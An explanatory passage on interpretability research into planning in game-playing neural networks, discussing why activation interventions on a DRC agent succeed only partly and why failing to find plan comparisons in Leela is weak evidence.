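Interventions can also fail for reasons unrelated to how a network normally works. When Taufeeque and colleagues changed the DRC's plan at one square, the activations at other squares still contained the old plan. The researchers think this contradiction may have caused some of the failures. Their probe predicted the agent's own movements fairly well, but changing the activations according to that probe redirected the agent in at most 20.7% of positions. When they later changed the path channels for the agent directly, the figure was 53.2%. The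 first probe had relied partly on channels that were only correlated with the plan.

Failing to find a comparison of plans is even weaker evidence. The 2024 study looked for a value attached to each plan and didn't find one, but routes in the same network compete through the weights that connect the path channels, where a probe for values would not have detected it. Leela is much larger, with about 109 million parameters compared with that network's 1.29 million, and researchers can't yet fully explain how it looks ahead. It could well compare lines of play in a way that their experiments were not designed to find.
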